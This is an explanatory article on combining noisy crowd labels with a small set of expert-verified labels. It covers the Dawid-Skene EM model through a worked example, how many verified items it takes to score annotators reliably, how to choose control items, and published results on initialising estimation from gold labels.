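# Using a small set of verified labels when learning from noisy crowd labels: when it helps and when it does not

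## How are true labels estimated from a crowd, and where can verified labels enter?

A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as a scan marked as showing a tumour or a comment marked as abusive. For a large dataset, the labels usually come from many annotators of uneven quality. An annotator here means any source of labels that can be wrong, such as a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a hand-written rule or a language model. Because single answers are unreliable, dataset builders collect several for each item and combine them. Experts make fewer mistakes but cost more, and in some fields the true answer is expensive for anybody to obtain. For example, finding out whether a suspicious region on a mammogram is cancer takes a biopsy. Many projects therefore have a large set of unverified crowd labels and a small set of verified labels, which an expert has checked and everyone then treats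 as correct. Much of the literature calls these verified labels "gold".

A verified label establishes the true label of one item. Its effect on the thousands of items no expert will check depends on where it enters the estimation.

### A small labelling task

Suppose a shop wants to know which listings in its catalogue describe the same product. In this example from *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017), annotators decide, for instance, whether "iPad Two 16GB WiFi White" matches "iPad 2nd generation 16GB WiFi White". In the invented table below, three annotators label four pairs of listings "same" (S) or "different" (D). An expert has time to check only one pair and finds that its listings describe different products.

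| Pair | A | B | C | Share of votes for "same" | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | S | S | 1 | not checked |
| 2 | S | S | D | 2/3 | D |
| 3 | D | D | D | 0 | not checked |
| 4 | D | S | D | 1/3 | not checked |

The simplest way to combine the answers is majority vote, which gives each item the label that most annotators chose. Here it yields S, S, D, D, which is wrong for pair 2. Majority vote treats all annotators as equally good. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning From Crowds* that if one true expert is outnumbered by novices who all make the same mistake, majority vote picks the novices' label. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016) prove in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* that, in a two-class task where a single accuracy describes each annotator, the error of majority vote falls as fast as the best possible method's only if all the accuracies are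 equal.

The obvious remedy is to give more accurate annotators more weight, but measuring an annotator's accuracy requires the true labels, which are what we are trying to estimate.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated observers' error rates and the true answers together. In their medical setting, several observers record facts about a patient, and nobody knows the patient's true response. Most later work on crowd labels builds on their model.

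The model describes each annotator by a confusion matrix. Write $x_{ij}$ for the answer of annotator $j$ on item $i$, $y_i$ for the item's unknown true class, and $K$ for the number of classes. The entries of the matrix are

$$\pi^{(j)}_{kl}=\Pr(x_{ij}=l \mid y_i=k),$$

with one row for each true class and one column for each possible answer. (Some authors put the true classes in the columns instead.) Zheng and colleagues give the example of an annotator with the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), who recognises 80% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. Since each row must add up to 1, an annotator has $K(K-1)$ free numbers: two in a yes-or-no task, ninety in a task with ten classes.

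Besides the confusion matrices, the model contains the share $\rho_k$ of items that belong to each class. It also assumes that annotators err independently of each other once the true class is given, so the probability of all the answers to one item is a product. Nobody knows the true class, so the likelihood sums over the possibilities:

$$L(\rho,\pi)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\prod_{j\in A_i}\pi^{(j)}_{k,\,x_{ij}}$$

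Here $N$ is the number of items and $A_i$ is the set of annotators who labelled item $i$. The aim is to find the class shares and confusion matrices that make the observed answers most probable. No formula gives that maximum directly, so Dawid and Skene found it by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two easy calculations.

The E-step takes the current class shares and confusion matrices as given and computes, for each item, the probability of each class:

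$$q_i(k)=\frac{\rho_k\prod_{j\in A_i}\pi^{(j)}_{k,\,x_{ij}}}{\sum_{k'}\rho_{k'}\prod_{j\in A_i}\pi^{(j)}_{k',\,x_{ij}}}$$

The M-step takes those probabilities as given and recomputes the class shares and confusion matrices by counting, with each item counted fractionally in every class it may belong to:

$$\pi^{(j)}_{kl}=\frac{\sum_{i\in I_j}q_i(k)\,\mathbf 1[x_{ij}=l]}{\sum_{i\in I_j}q_i(k)},\qquad \rho_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(k)$$

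$I_j$ is the set of items that annotator $j$ labelled, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

In a two-class task, the E-step amounts to a weighted vote. Raykar and colleagues show that an annotator's weight is the log-odds of their sensitivity (the chance of recognising a positive item) plus the log-odds of their specificity (the chance of recognising a negative one). One of their simulated radiologists, an expert with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, has a weight of 5.1. Another, a novice with 0.57 and 0.62, has a weight of 0.8. If both classes are equally common, one such expert outweighs five such novices who disagree, whether the expert labels the item positive or negative.

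### One round by hand

EM needs starting probabilities for the true labels, and a common choice is the vote shares. Raykar and colleagues use them, as does *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2022). For the four pairs of listings, the starting probabilities of "same" are therefore 1, 2/3, 0 and 1/3. These do not yet include the expert's finding on pair 2.

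The M-step comes first. The four probabilities add up to 2, so the estimated share of matching pairs is 2/4, or one half. Annotator A answered "same" on pairs 1 and 2, whose probabilities add up to 1 + 2/3 = 5/3, so A's estimated chance of recognising a matching pair is (5/3)/2 = 5/6. The remaining estimates are calculated the same way.

| Annotator | Answers "same" when the pair matches | Answers "different" when it does not |
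|---|---|---|
| A | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| B | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/2 | 1 |

B and C both have an accuracy of 3/4, so a method with one number per annotator would rate them alike. Their confusion matrices differ because B answers "same" too often and C answers "different" too often. B's answer of "different" is therefore strong evidence, but B's answer of "same" is weak evidence.

The E-step next recomputes the probability of "same" for each pair. For pair 2, the answers were S, S, D. If the pair matches, the product is 1/2 × 5/6 × 1 × 1/2 = 5/24. If it does not, the product is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/24. The probability of "same" is therefore 5/24 divided by 6/24, which is 5/6. A symmetric calculation lowers pair 4 from 1/3 to 1/6, and pairs 1 and 3 do not change.

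The procedure therefore keeps the majority's answers and only raises the confidence assigned to them. Each further round halves the remaining doubt about pair 2, raising confidence in the majority's answer to 11/12 and then 23/24, and A's estimated error rate approaches zero. The only basis for that estimate is that A agreed with the majority every time, and the expert's check shows that A was wrong on pair 2.

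In the toy example, B's and C's perfect entries imply zeros only because the table is so small. In real use, a single zero in the product rules out a class whatever everyone else answered, so implementations add small artificial counts to each entry, a practice known as smoothing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) note in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that each round of EM increases the likelihood, but that different starting values can lead to different local optima. One possible use of verified labels is therefore to set the starting values.

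### Two assumptions

The first assumption is independence, meaning that once the true class is given, one annotator's mistake carries no information about another's. Gao and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and with known confusion matrices, the lowest achievable error rate shrinks exponentially in the number of annotators. If every annotator in a two-class task is right 80% of the time, each added annotator multiplies the error by roughly 0.8, so ten more cut it to about a tenth. Ten copies of the same annotator would not reduce the error, but the likelihood above would still treat their labels as independent evidence.

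Raykar and colleagues concede in a footnote that the assumption "is not true in general", since almost all radiologists give the same label when a cancer is advanced. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, give the example of annotators with similar training. Some extensions loosen the model. GLAD, for example, gives every item a difficulty and every annotator an ability, and lets the chance of a correct answer depend on the product of the two. This accounts for agreement on easy items, but not for several annotators choosing the same wrong answer for a common reason.

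*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene when several language models label the same items and the researcher suspects "systematic annotator-specific biases". This advice is sound for biases specific to one annotator, because a confusion matrix can record that annotator's habits and the E-step can discount them. But when several annotators tend to make the same mistake on the same items or classes, Dawid-Skene counts their agreement as evidence that the label is correct, and if they form a majority, the estimate can repeat their mistake.

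The second assumption is that most annotators are better than chance. Without it, the likelihood cannot determine which class is which. If we swap the two class names in the estimates from the worked round, matching pairs become non-matching ones and vice versa, and the two rows of every confusion matrix trade places. Annotator A now recognises a matching pair with probability 1/6 instead of 5/6. The likelihood is exactly the same, because the swap only changes the order in which its products are summed. The crowd's answers therefore fit equally well whether most annotators are reliable or most are worse than chance. With $K$ classes there are $K!$ such renamings, which is six for three classes and more than three million for ten.

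Something outside the crowd labels has to break the tie. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the usual assumption, that the correct answer is the most likely one in each row of an annotator's matrix. Zhang and colleagues show that a weaker assumption can be enough. They divide the annotators into three groups and require only that, on average within each group, the correct label is more probable than any particular wrong one, so individual annotators can be very inaccurate. Gao and colleagues observe that even inaccurate annotators can be useful. In a two-class task, an annotator who is right 20% of the time carries as much information as one who is right 80% of the time, because an algorithm can invert the answers. To do this, the algorithm must know which of the two kinds of annotator it is dealing with.

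Verified labels can show which estimated class is which, but a handful may be too few. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models repeated judgements by a language model, some fits ranked the items backwards even though 5% of them had verified labels, because the statistical model allowed error rates worse than chance. Requiring error rates to be better than chance is safer than relying on a few verified labels to prevent such reversals.

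### Five uses of verified labels

The most direct use of verified labels is to score annotators. Each annotator labels some items whose answers the organiser already knows, either openly before the real work starts (a qualification test) or without knowing which items they are (a hidden test). Their answers on those items give a confusion matrix or a simple accuracy for each annotator. If the organiser then keeps the scores fixed and applies them to every other item, the result is a two-stage estimate. The verified labels alone determine the scores, so they affect every later decision, and agreement in the crowd cannot revise the scores. This is also the method's weakness. On pair 2 of the toy task, C scores one out of one and A and B each score zero out of one, and a two-stage estimate would use those scores unchanged on every other item.

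Initialising uses verified labels only to set the starting values of EM. The E-step and M-step then run on the crowd labels alone, so the verified labels can affect the result only by changing which local optimum EM reaches. In the toy task, suppose the expert's finding sets the starting probability of "same" for pair 2 to 0 instead of 2/3, while the other three pairs start at their vote shares. The probability rises to 0.29 after one round, 0.43 after two and 0.56 after three. Pair 2 has then returned to the majority's answer, and further rounds push the probability towards 1.

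*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the answers of two language-model classifiers and uses 400 human labels to initialise the class shares and confusion matrices, "anchoring the EM process". Starting values alone do not hold the estimates in place, but they may matter more than usual with only two annotators. Two annotators and two classes produce three free frequencies from which to estimate five unknowns, so many different solutions fit equally well and EM tends to stop at one favoured by the starting values. The study's smoothing, which gives extra weight to correct answers, also affects the estimates in every round.

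Clamping holds each verified item at its true class, with probability 1, in every round, so the E-step updates only the unverified items. The M-step then counts both kinds together. Zheng and colleagues handle hidden tests this way, and they find that nine of the 17 methods they survey can easily incorporate verified labels in the same way. In the toy task, clamping pair 2 to "different" changes the estimates for the annotators as well as the label for the pair. EM now estimates that C never errs, while A mislabels one in three non-matching pairs and B two in three. One verified label changes the result this much only because the table is tiny. The M-step gives a verified item the same weight as any other item, so for an annotator who labelled everything, 200 verified items among 20,000 contribute a hundredth of the total.

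The remaining two uses concern training the classifier. One can first run EM and then train the classifier on the resulting probabilities $q_i(k)$, which serve as pseudo-labels, that is, estimates that stand in for the true labels. Or one can learn the classifier and the annotators' error rates jointly, as Raykar and colleagues do. Either approach can include verified labels.

Correcting labels or losses means using the verified items to estimate what mistakes the noisy labels contain, then adjusting the training data or the training objective before the classifier learns from the rest. If a fifth of the verified pairs that the crowd marked "same" are in fact different, one can lower the confidence of all "same" labels, or change the loss (the penalty that training minimises) to allow for such mistakes. Once computed, the correction usually stays fixed and applies at every training step,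 so the verified labels influence training even if the classifier is never trained on a verified item directly.

Fine-tuning reverses the order. The classifier first trains on only the noisy labels, then continues training on the verified ones. The verified labels can change what the classifier has learned, but they don't change the crowd labels or the annotators' scores.

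## How many verified items does it take to tell which annotators are reliable?

As early as 2008, researchers weighted each Mechanical Turk worker's votes by that worker's record against verified expert labels. Compared with majority vote, accuracy rose by an average of 4 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points when they judged which of two events came first. But the researchers estimated the weights from 95% of the items at a time, which is far more verified data than most projects have. Weights estimated from a small verified set are uncertain.

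### Sampling error

If an annotator has a true accuracy of $p$ and answers $n$ verified items, the typical distance between the score and $p$ is the standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On 50 verified items, the measured accuracy of an annotator who is right 77% of the time has a standard error of 6.0 percentage points, so it will usually fall between 65% and 89%. For an annotator who is right 90% of the time, the standard error is 4.2 points and the usual range is 82% to 98%. If their mistakes are independent, the weaker annotator scores at least as high as the stronger one about one time in 20.

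This risk grows with the number of annotators. With twenty annotators at 77% and one at 90%, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the twenty ties with or beats the best annotator.

With 200 items, the standard errors fall to 3.0 and 2.1 points, and the weaker of the two annotators scores as high as the stronger less than one time in a thousand. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, and 200 are still too few to reliably rank annotators who are closer together. The table gives the number of verified items at which the true gap between two annotators equals two or three standard errors of the difference between their scores. At two standard errors, the scores still rank the two annotators in the wrong order about 2% of the time, and at three, about 0.1%.

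| True accuracies | Items for two standard errors | Items for three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 77% and 90% | 64 | 143 |
| 85% and 90% | 348 | 783 |
| 88% and 90% | 1,956 | 4,401 |

Estimating an annotator's confusion matrix takes more verified items than estimating a single accuracy, because each row is estimated only from the items of one class. If one comment in ten is abusive, 200 verified comments include about 20 abusive ones. For an annotator who recognises 80% of abusive comments, an estimate of that rate from 20 comments has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With ten equally common classes, 200 items also give about 20 per row, and each row has nine free parameters to estimate.

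The number of verified items needed depends on what the scores are for. Ten are enough to catch most people who answer at random. In a two-class task with a pass mark of eight out of ten, about 95% of guessers fail and 93% of annotators with 90% accuracy pass. But the same test is nearly useless for judging an annotator with 77% accuracy, who passes 59% of the time.

Weighting votes takes more verified items than screening annotators. The log-odds weight from the Dawid-Skene model is 2.2 for an accuracy of 90% and 1.2 for 77%, but it is infinite for a perfect score. On ten verified items, an annotator who is 90% accurate has a 35% chance of a perfect score, and one who is 77% accurate has a 7% chance. Without smoothing, one lucky annotator could outvote everybody else on every item.

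### The price of a control item

The verified items in a hidden test, called control items, take time that annotators could spend on items with unknown answers. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) worked out how many control items to use given this trade-off. They studied numerical answers, such as prices, because the error then has an exact formula.

In their basic model, the answer of annotator $j$ on item $i$ is

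$$x_{ij}=\mu_i+b_j+\xi_{ij},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the true value, $b_j$ is the annotator's personal bias and $\xi_{ij}$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Crowd answers alone cannot determine the biases. If we raise every true value by 5 and lower every bias by 5, the model predicts exactly the same answers. At least one verified value has to fix the level.

The two-stage estimator first takes each annotator's average error on $k$ control items as the estimate of their bias. It then subtracts that estimate from the annotator's answers on the target items (the ones with unknown answers) and averages the corrected answers for each item. A single corrected answer has two sources of error. Its own noise contributes $\sigma^2$, and the estimated bias, an average over $k$ noisy answers, contributes $\sigma^2/k$. Averaging over the $r$ annotators who answered the item divides the total by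 $r$, so the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1+\frac1k\right).$$

More control items shrink the second factor, but they also reduce $r$. If each of $m$ annotators answers $\ell$ items in all and there are $n_t$ target items, then $r=m(\ell-k)/n_t$. The error is smallest when $k=\sqrt{\ell+1}-1$, roughly the square root of the annotator's workload. The next table shows the trade-off for a workload of 100 items, with as many annotators as target items.

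| Control items per annotator | Answers per target item | Squared error, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.0202 |
| 3 | 97 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 91 | 0.0122 |
| 25 | 75 | 0.0139 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0204 |

Nine control items give the lowest error, but any number from three to 25 gives an error within about 14% of that minimum. Using one control item gives about the same error as using fifty. If the organiser knew every bias in advance and needed no control items, the error would be 0.0100. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler show that at the optimum the loss comes equally from the $k$ useful answers that the control items displace and from the remaining uncertainty about the biases, which is equivalent to losing another $k$ answers.

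When annotators differ in how noisy they are, there is more to estimate, so the best number of control items rises to about $\sqrt{2\ell}$ if only the noise varies and $\sqrt{3\ell}$ if both noise and bias vary. For a workload of $\ell = 100$, the more exact versions of these formulas give 12 and 15.

The joint estimator makes better use of the same answers. It holds the control items at their true values and estimates the biases and the unknown values together by maximising the likelihood of all the answers. If one annotator's answers average three dollars more than another's on the items they share, their biases probably differ by about three dollars, and no verified items are needed to estimate that difference. The control items are needed only to estimate the common level of the biases, and the control answers of all the annotators are pooled to do this.

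The joint estimator therefore needs far fewer control items. With random assignment and as many annotators as target items, the best number per annotator is about $\ell/\sqrt{n_t}$, where $\ell$ is the workload and $n_t$ is the number of target items. For a workload of 100, that is about five control items per annotator when there are 400 target items, and only one when there are 10,000. This depends on annotators sharing enough items. If two groups of annotators had no target items in common, only control items could reveal a difference in bias between the groups.

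All of these formulas count the annotators' time but not the expert's, which matters when verification is the scarce resource. If a hundred annotators answer the same nine control items, that takes 900 answers but only nine verifications. When the annotators are language models, an extra answer usually costs little, so every model can label every verified item. The trade-off then largely disappears, and sampling error determines how many verified items are enough.

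### Prices, football and a wrong model

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler tested both estimators on two sets of real answers. In the first, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items, and all of them tended to guess too low. Only control items can reveal a bias that the whole crowd shares. Correcting for this bias worked much better on these data than assuming no bias and giving more weight to the less noisy students.

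In the second dataset, 386 people predicted the points difference in 245 American football games. Bookmakers' point spreads served as the truth. The forecasters had no systematic bias, but some were noisier than others, and weighting them by noise worked better than correcting for bias. A model that estimated both a bias and a noise level for each person did best on both datasets when each person answered many items. With few items it could overfit, because it had twice as many parameters to estimate from the same answers.

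The formulas predicted the best number of control items well for football. For prices, the best number was larger than predicted, but using the predicted number hardly increased the error.

In one simulation, annotators differed in both bias and noise, with biases that averaged 1, but the model used to analyse their answers wrongly assumed no bias at all. Even with this serious mismatch, the best number of control items for the two-stage estimator stayed close to the prediction. The joint estimator needed almost half of each annotator's workload to be control items, and its error was still clearly larger than that of the two-stage estimator.

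The joint estimator's strength is that it can use items with unknown answers to estimate how reliable annotators are, but it has to rely on its model to do so, which is why it fails here. If annotators answer one unit too high on average, the consensus is also one unit too high, and an unbiased annotator looks inaccurate. The two-stage estimator doesn't use the consensus to score annotators. It still can't correct a bias that its model leaves out, but it doesn't give annotators higher scores for sharing that bias.

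Liu, Steyvers and Ihler recommend the joint estimator with a minimal number of control items if the model fits. If it doesn't, they recommend the two-stage estimator, more control items or a better model. An organiser seldom knows in advance whether the model fits. Control items can show whether its estimates match known answers, but a set just large enough to fix the common level is too small for that check. The square-root rule is therefore a better default than the minimum, although it is only an analogy for class labels because the proofs concern numerical answers.

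### Scores from four or ten items

Scoring annotators on a very small verified set can make results worse if a method uses the scores badly. In *Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds*, Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin (2012) gave the same four gold examples to two methods for choosing annotators. One method improved, but the other became substantially worse.

Both methods estimate a whole crowd's majority vote when only some of its members are paid to vote. The "gold" labels in this experiment are therefore the entire crowd's majority votes, not expert labels, but the arithmetic would be the same with either.

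Their own method, CrowdSense, starts each item with the two annotators with the best records and one chosen at random. It then adds annotators, best first, while the next vote could overturn the result or bring it close to a tie. An annotator's quality is the share of past answers that agreed with the group, after adding an equal number of imaginary agreements and disagreements. This pulls scores based on few answers towards one half. With ten of each, an annotator who agreed with the group on their only answer gets 0.52, while one who agreed on 99 out of 100 gets 0.91.

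The other method, IEThresh, ranks annotators by how good they might plausibly be. It takes the average of an annotator's record, with +1 for each agreement and −1 for each disagreement, and adds a margin for uncertainty:

$$\text{upper bound}=\text{mean}+t\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the record, $n$ is its length and $t$ is a constant from Student's t-distribution, about 3.18 for four answers and the usual 95% interval. The margin is meant to give annotators with short records a chance to prove themselves. But an annotator who agreed all four times has a standard deviation of zero and therefore no margin.

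| Agreements out of four | IEThresh upper bound | CrowdSense quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.09 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.42 |

An annotator who labeled all four gold examples correctly ranks below one who got three wrong. IEThresh then asks every annotator whose bound exceeds a set fraction of the highest bound, 0.97 in this comparison by Ertekin and colleagues. At first, it would ask only annotators with exactly one disagreement. The gold examples were accurate, but the formula treated a lack of variation in four answers as certainty. The researchers suggest that an interval designed for counts of right and wrong answers might avoid the problem.

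The opposite mistake is to trust short records too much. When Ertekin and colleagues removed the imaginary answers from CrowdSense, its accuracy fell markedly, because a few early mistakes could keep a good annotator from getting more work.

Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, penalise uncertain scores instead. They wanted to know whether to hire as many annotators as the budget allows or only a few good ones. For a task with $K$ classes, an annotator with an observed accuracy of $\hat w$ on $n$ control items gets the value

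$$G=(K\hat w-1)^2-\frac{K^2\,\hat w(1-\hat w)}{n-1}.$$

The first term measures how far the annotator is from guessing, and the second subtracts the part of that distance that chance alone would produce. In a two-class task, an annotator who labels nine of ten verified items correctly scores 0.60, and one who labels seven of ten correctly scores 0.07. An annotator who labels 28 of 40 correctly, which is also 70%, scores 0.14.

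The value of a group is the sum of its members' values divided by the square root of its size, so adding a weak member can lower it. Three annotators who each answer nine out of ten items correctly have a group value of 1.04, which drops to 0.93 if an annotator with seven correct answers out of ten joins them. The penalty has a flaw similar to that of IEThresh, though here it favours lucky annotators, because after ten correct answers out of ten the estimated uncertainty is zero and the formula subtracts nothing.

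Ten control items per annotator were still enough to be useful. Li and Liu used three real datasets: a general-knowledge test (31 annotators), a task of matching words to Wikipedia pages (35), and photographs of two similar bird species (39). Their method chose fewer than ten annotators each time, and these small groups did at least as well as much larger ones. On the knowledge test, the accuracy of EM fell once more than about ten annotators took part, even though they joined in order of their scores. Li and Liu attribute this to less reliable annotators distorting EM's estimates of everyone's reliability.

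Their simulations used between three and 45 control items. Every selection method improved with more items, and the advantage of the penalty shrank as the scores became more certain. The annotators ranged from much worse than guessing to nearly perfect, so even a rough ranking was valuable. If all the annotators were between 85% and 90% accurate, ten items would give almost no information about which were better.

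Annotators do not have to label the verified items themselves. *End-to-End Learning from Noisy Crowd to Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Younesian, Hong and colleagues, 2020) trains a separate image classifier on each annotator's labels and runs it on a small verified set. It then uses the classifier's average predictions for each true class as an estimate of the annotator's confusion matrix.

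With six simulated annotators who were wrong 80% of the time on average, this gave combined labels with an error rate of 55.7%, compared with 67.8% for a method without verified labels. With ten annotators who were wrong 40% of the time, the method without verified labels did better, with an error rate of 1.8% compared with 2.9%. Ten moderately good annotators who make independent mistakes already provide a lot of information about each other, so a noisy outside score may add little. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the verified labels, because the two methods differ in other ways and the stand-in classifier also makes mistakes.

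### Choosing the control items

A score on control items predicts an annotator's accuracy elsewhere only if the control items resemble the rest. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for control items in preference data, where annotators choose the better of two answers from a language model. The items should have clear answers, because if careful people split evenly on a question, nobody can tell a thoughtful choice from a random one. They should also have the same format as the other items and come from the same distribution, so that annotators treat both kinds alike.

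Liu, Cai and colleagues find such items with a reward model, a model that predicts which answer people will prefer. They shortlist the pairs on which its predictions are most confident and suggest that experts check them. On most of the six datasets they examined, the predictions matched the existing labels for more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs.

They tested the approach with 90 annotators on the platform Prolific. Each labelled nine pairs, two of which were control items that decided a bonus. Half of the annotators got control items that looked like the other pairs, and half got control items that explicitly told them which answer to choose, as attention checks in surveys often do. With ordinary-looking control items, annotators who passed labelled 92.2% of the remaining pairs correctly, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With explicit instructions, the figures were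 90.3% and 83.3%.

Both kinds of check separated careful annotators from careless ones, but there is only weak evidence that ordinary-looking items do it better. With only seven other pairs per person, the score of an annotator who is 90% accurate has a standard error of 11 points, so a four-point difference between two gaps could easily be chance.

The two requirements also conflict. Items with very clear answers are easier than average, so accuracy on them overstates accuracy on the rest. The seven other pairs in this experiment also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment cannot show whether passing predicts good judgement on hard pairs. Clear items are suitable for testing effort, but scores used as vote weights or as starting values for EM should come from a random sample of the real items, including the difficult ones.

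When one class is rare, a random sample leaves few verified items for that row of the confusion matrix. Adding extra items of the rare class does not distort the rows, since each row takes the true class as given, though the overall accuracy then needs reweighting. Choosing the extra items by the crowd's answers makes the rows inaccurate. For example, if an organiser verifies only comments that most annotators called abusive, the annotators will seem better at recognising abuse than they are.

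Annotators can also learn to spot control questions. In their review of earlier work, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, report that workers notice and flag repeated control questions when the pool is small. An annotator who recognises these questions can answer them carefully and rush through the rest. Partly for this reason, Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred control questions. This security concern is a reason to use more control questions in addition to sampling error.

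Annotators may adjust their effort in response to tests even when they cannot identify the test questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues model an annotator who earns a bonus for passing and chooses how much effort to make. If effort were fixed safely above the pass mark, the variance of the pass/fail outcome would shrink exponentially with the number of questions $n$. But a longer, more precise test also lets the annotator reduce effort to just above the mark. The researchers prove that the variance then falls, at best, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. At that rate, going from 50 to 200 questions cuts the variance to a little under half.

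Some organisers reveal the control items by showing annotators the right answer after each one. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested five common remedies for poor work, including bonuses and extra pay for crowded images, on a task of drawing boxes around faces. Only this "visible gold" improved quality, and their best version raised box accuracy by 7.5% over the baseline. Used this way, the verified items also serve as training material, so an annotator's earlier scores become out of date if the annotator improves.

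### Is accuracy the right criterion?

It makes sense to prefer accurate annotators when the labels themselves are the product, as with the shop's list of duplicate listings. But if the labels are only used to train a classifier, what matters is which mistakes the classifier learns.

Suppose a classifier labels comments as abusive or harmless from their wording alone. One tired annotator mislabels one comment in six, regardless of wording. Another mislabels only one in ten, but almost all of those are harmless comments in one dialect that the annotator labels abusive. With enough data, the first annotator's mistakes largely average out, while the classifier learns to repeat the second annotator's prejudice, so the less accurate annotator may produce the better classifier.

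Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for squared error and simple linear learners. In the clearest case, an annotator's error $e$ splits into a part the learner can represent, $e_{\parallel}$, and a part it cannot, $e_{\perp}$. The annotator's own squared error is $\|e_{\parallel}\|^2+\|e_{\perp}\|^2$. The squared error of a learner trained on that annotator's labels is

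$$A+\|e_{\parallel}\|^2,$$

where $A$ is the error it would have with perfect labels. The learner filters out $e_{\perp}$ completely. In one of their examples, the annotators have the same average squared error, 5, in two different situations, yet the trained model's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

No amount of unlabelled data can show which annotators are best in this sense. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the annotators' answers and the models trained on them are identical, but the truth differs. The best mixture gives the first annotator a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8 in one situation, and the reverse in the other, so only verified labels can distinguish them.

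Telling which annotators are reliable takes a modest number of verified labels. Because the learner is linear, one can train a separate model on each annotator's labels and use the verified labels only to decide how to mix the models. The expected loss from choosing the wrong mixture is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$ for $m$ annotators and $n$ verified labels, however many features the model has. To keep this bound the same, ten annotators need about three times as many verified labels as four. In practice, this is a reason to test the trained models on the verified items instead of testing the annotators.

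So far the support for this is mathematical. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between an annotator's accuracy and their value to the learner was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally, and 0.34 when they followed a pattern. All the data were synthetic, and the proofs do not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is misleading in real annotation projects. A project that can train a model for each annotator can use its verified items to check this directly for its own annotators.

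Their analysis also shows why ranking annotators individually is a poor way to choose a group. Adding an annotator improves the best mixture only if the errors the learner would inherit from that annotator overlap little enough with those already in the mixture. A mediocre annotator with unusual mistakes can therefore improve the mixture even when an excellent one who makes the same mistakes as the rest would not.

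## Does starting the estimation from verified labels change its result?

One can use scores from verified items as starting values for EM, rather than as final weights, and refine them with the crowd labels. Even an imprecise score would be useful if it led EM to a better solution. Zheng and colleagues tested this on five crowdsourced datasets and found that it usually changes the result very little.

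### Twenty known tasks per annotator

They ran eight of their 17 methods twice, once with the usual starting values and once with values based on how each annotator did on 20 tasks with known answers, and changed nothing else. The other nine methods could not start this way. The eight included Dawid-Skene, ZC, PM and CATD. Dawid-Skene and ZC both use EM, but ZC gives each annotator a single accuracy. PM and CATD alternate between taking a weighted vote and updating the weights, and CATD gives extra weight to annotators who have answered many tasks.

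The annotators took a real 20-task test in only one dataset, which asked whether tweets were positive about a company. For the others, the researchers simulated a test by drawing 20 of each annotator's answers at random, with replacement, and checking them against the true labels. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the usual start and then with the start from verified labels.

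| Task | Answers per item | Dawid-Skene | ZC | CATD | PM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching products | 3 | 93.66 → 93.98 | 92.80 → 92.95 | 92.66 → 93.11 | 89.81 → 90.55 |
| Relevance of documents | 4.9 | 61.30 → 61.42 | 48.21 → 55.24 | 45.32 → 44.09 | 59.02 → 59.41 |
| Adult content of websites | 8.4 | 36.05 → 36.93 | 35.34 → 35.54 | 36.23 → 35.68 | 36.50 → 36.70 |
| Positive tweets | 20 | 96.00 → 95.90 | 95.10 → 95.10 | 95.50 → 95.50 | 95.04 → 95.10 |

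For Dawid-Skene, accuracy rises by 0.32 percentage points on products, or about 27 of 8,315 pairs, and falls by one tweet in 1,000 on tweets. Zheng and colleagues list a gain of 1.16 points for the websites, but their two accuracies differ by only 0.88, which is about 13 of the 1,517 websites with a known answer. Accuracy is a lenient measure for the products because about 88% of the pairs do not match. The F1 score, which counts both missed and false matches, rose from 71.6% to 72.4%.

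The one large gain is ZC's seven points on document relevance. With its usual start, ZC scored six points below majority vote, which got 54.2% right. Starting from verified labels raised it to one point above majority vote. But Dawid-Skene reached 61.3% on the same answers without any verified labels, so switching models would have helped almost twice as much as changing the start.

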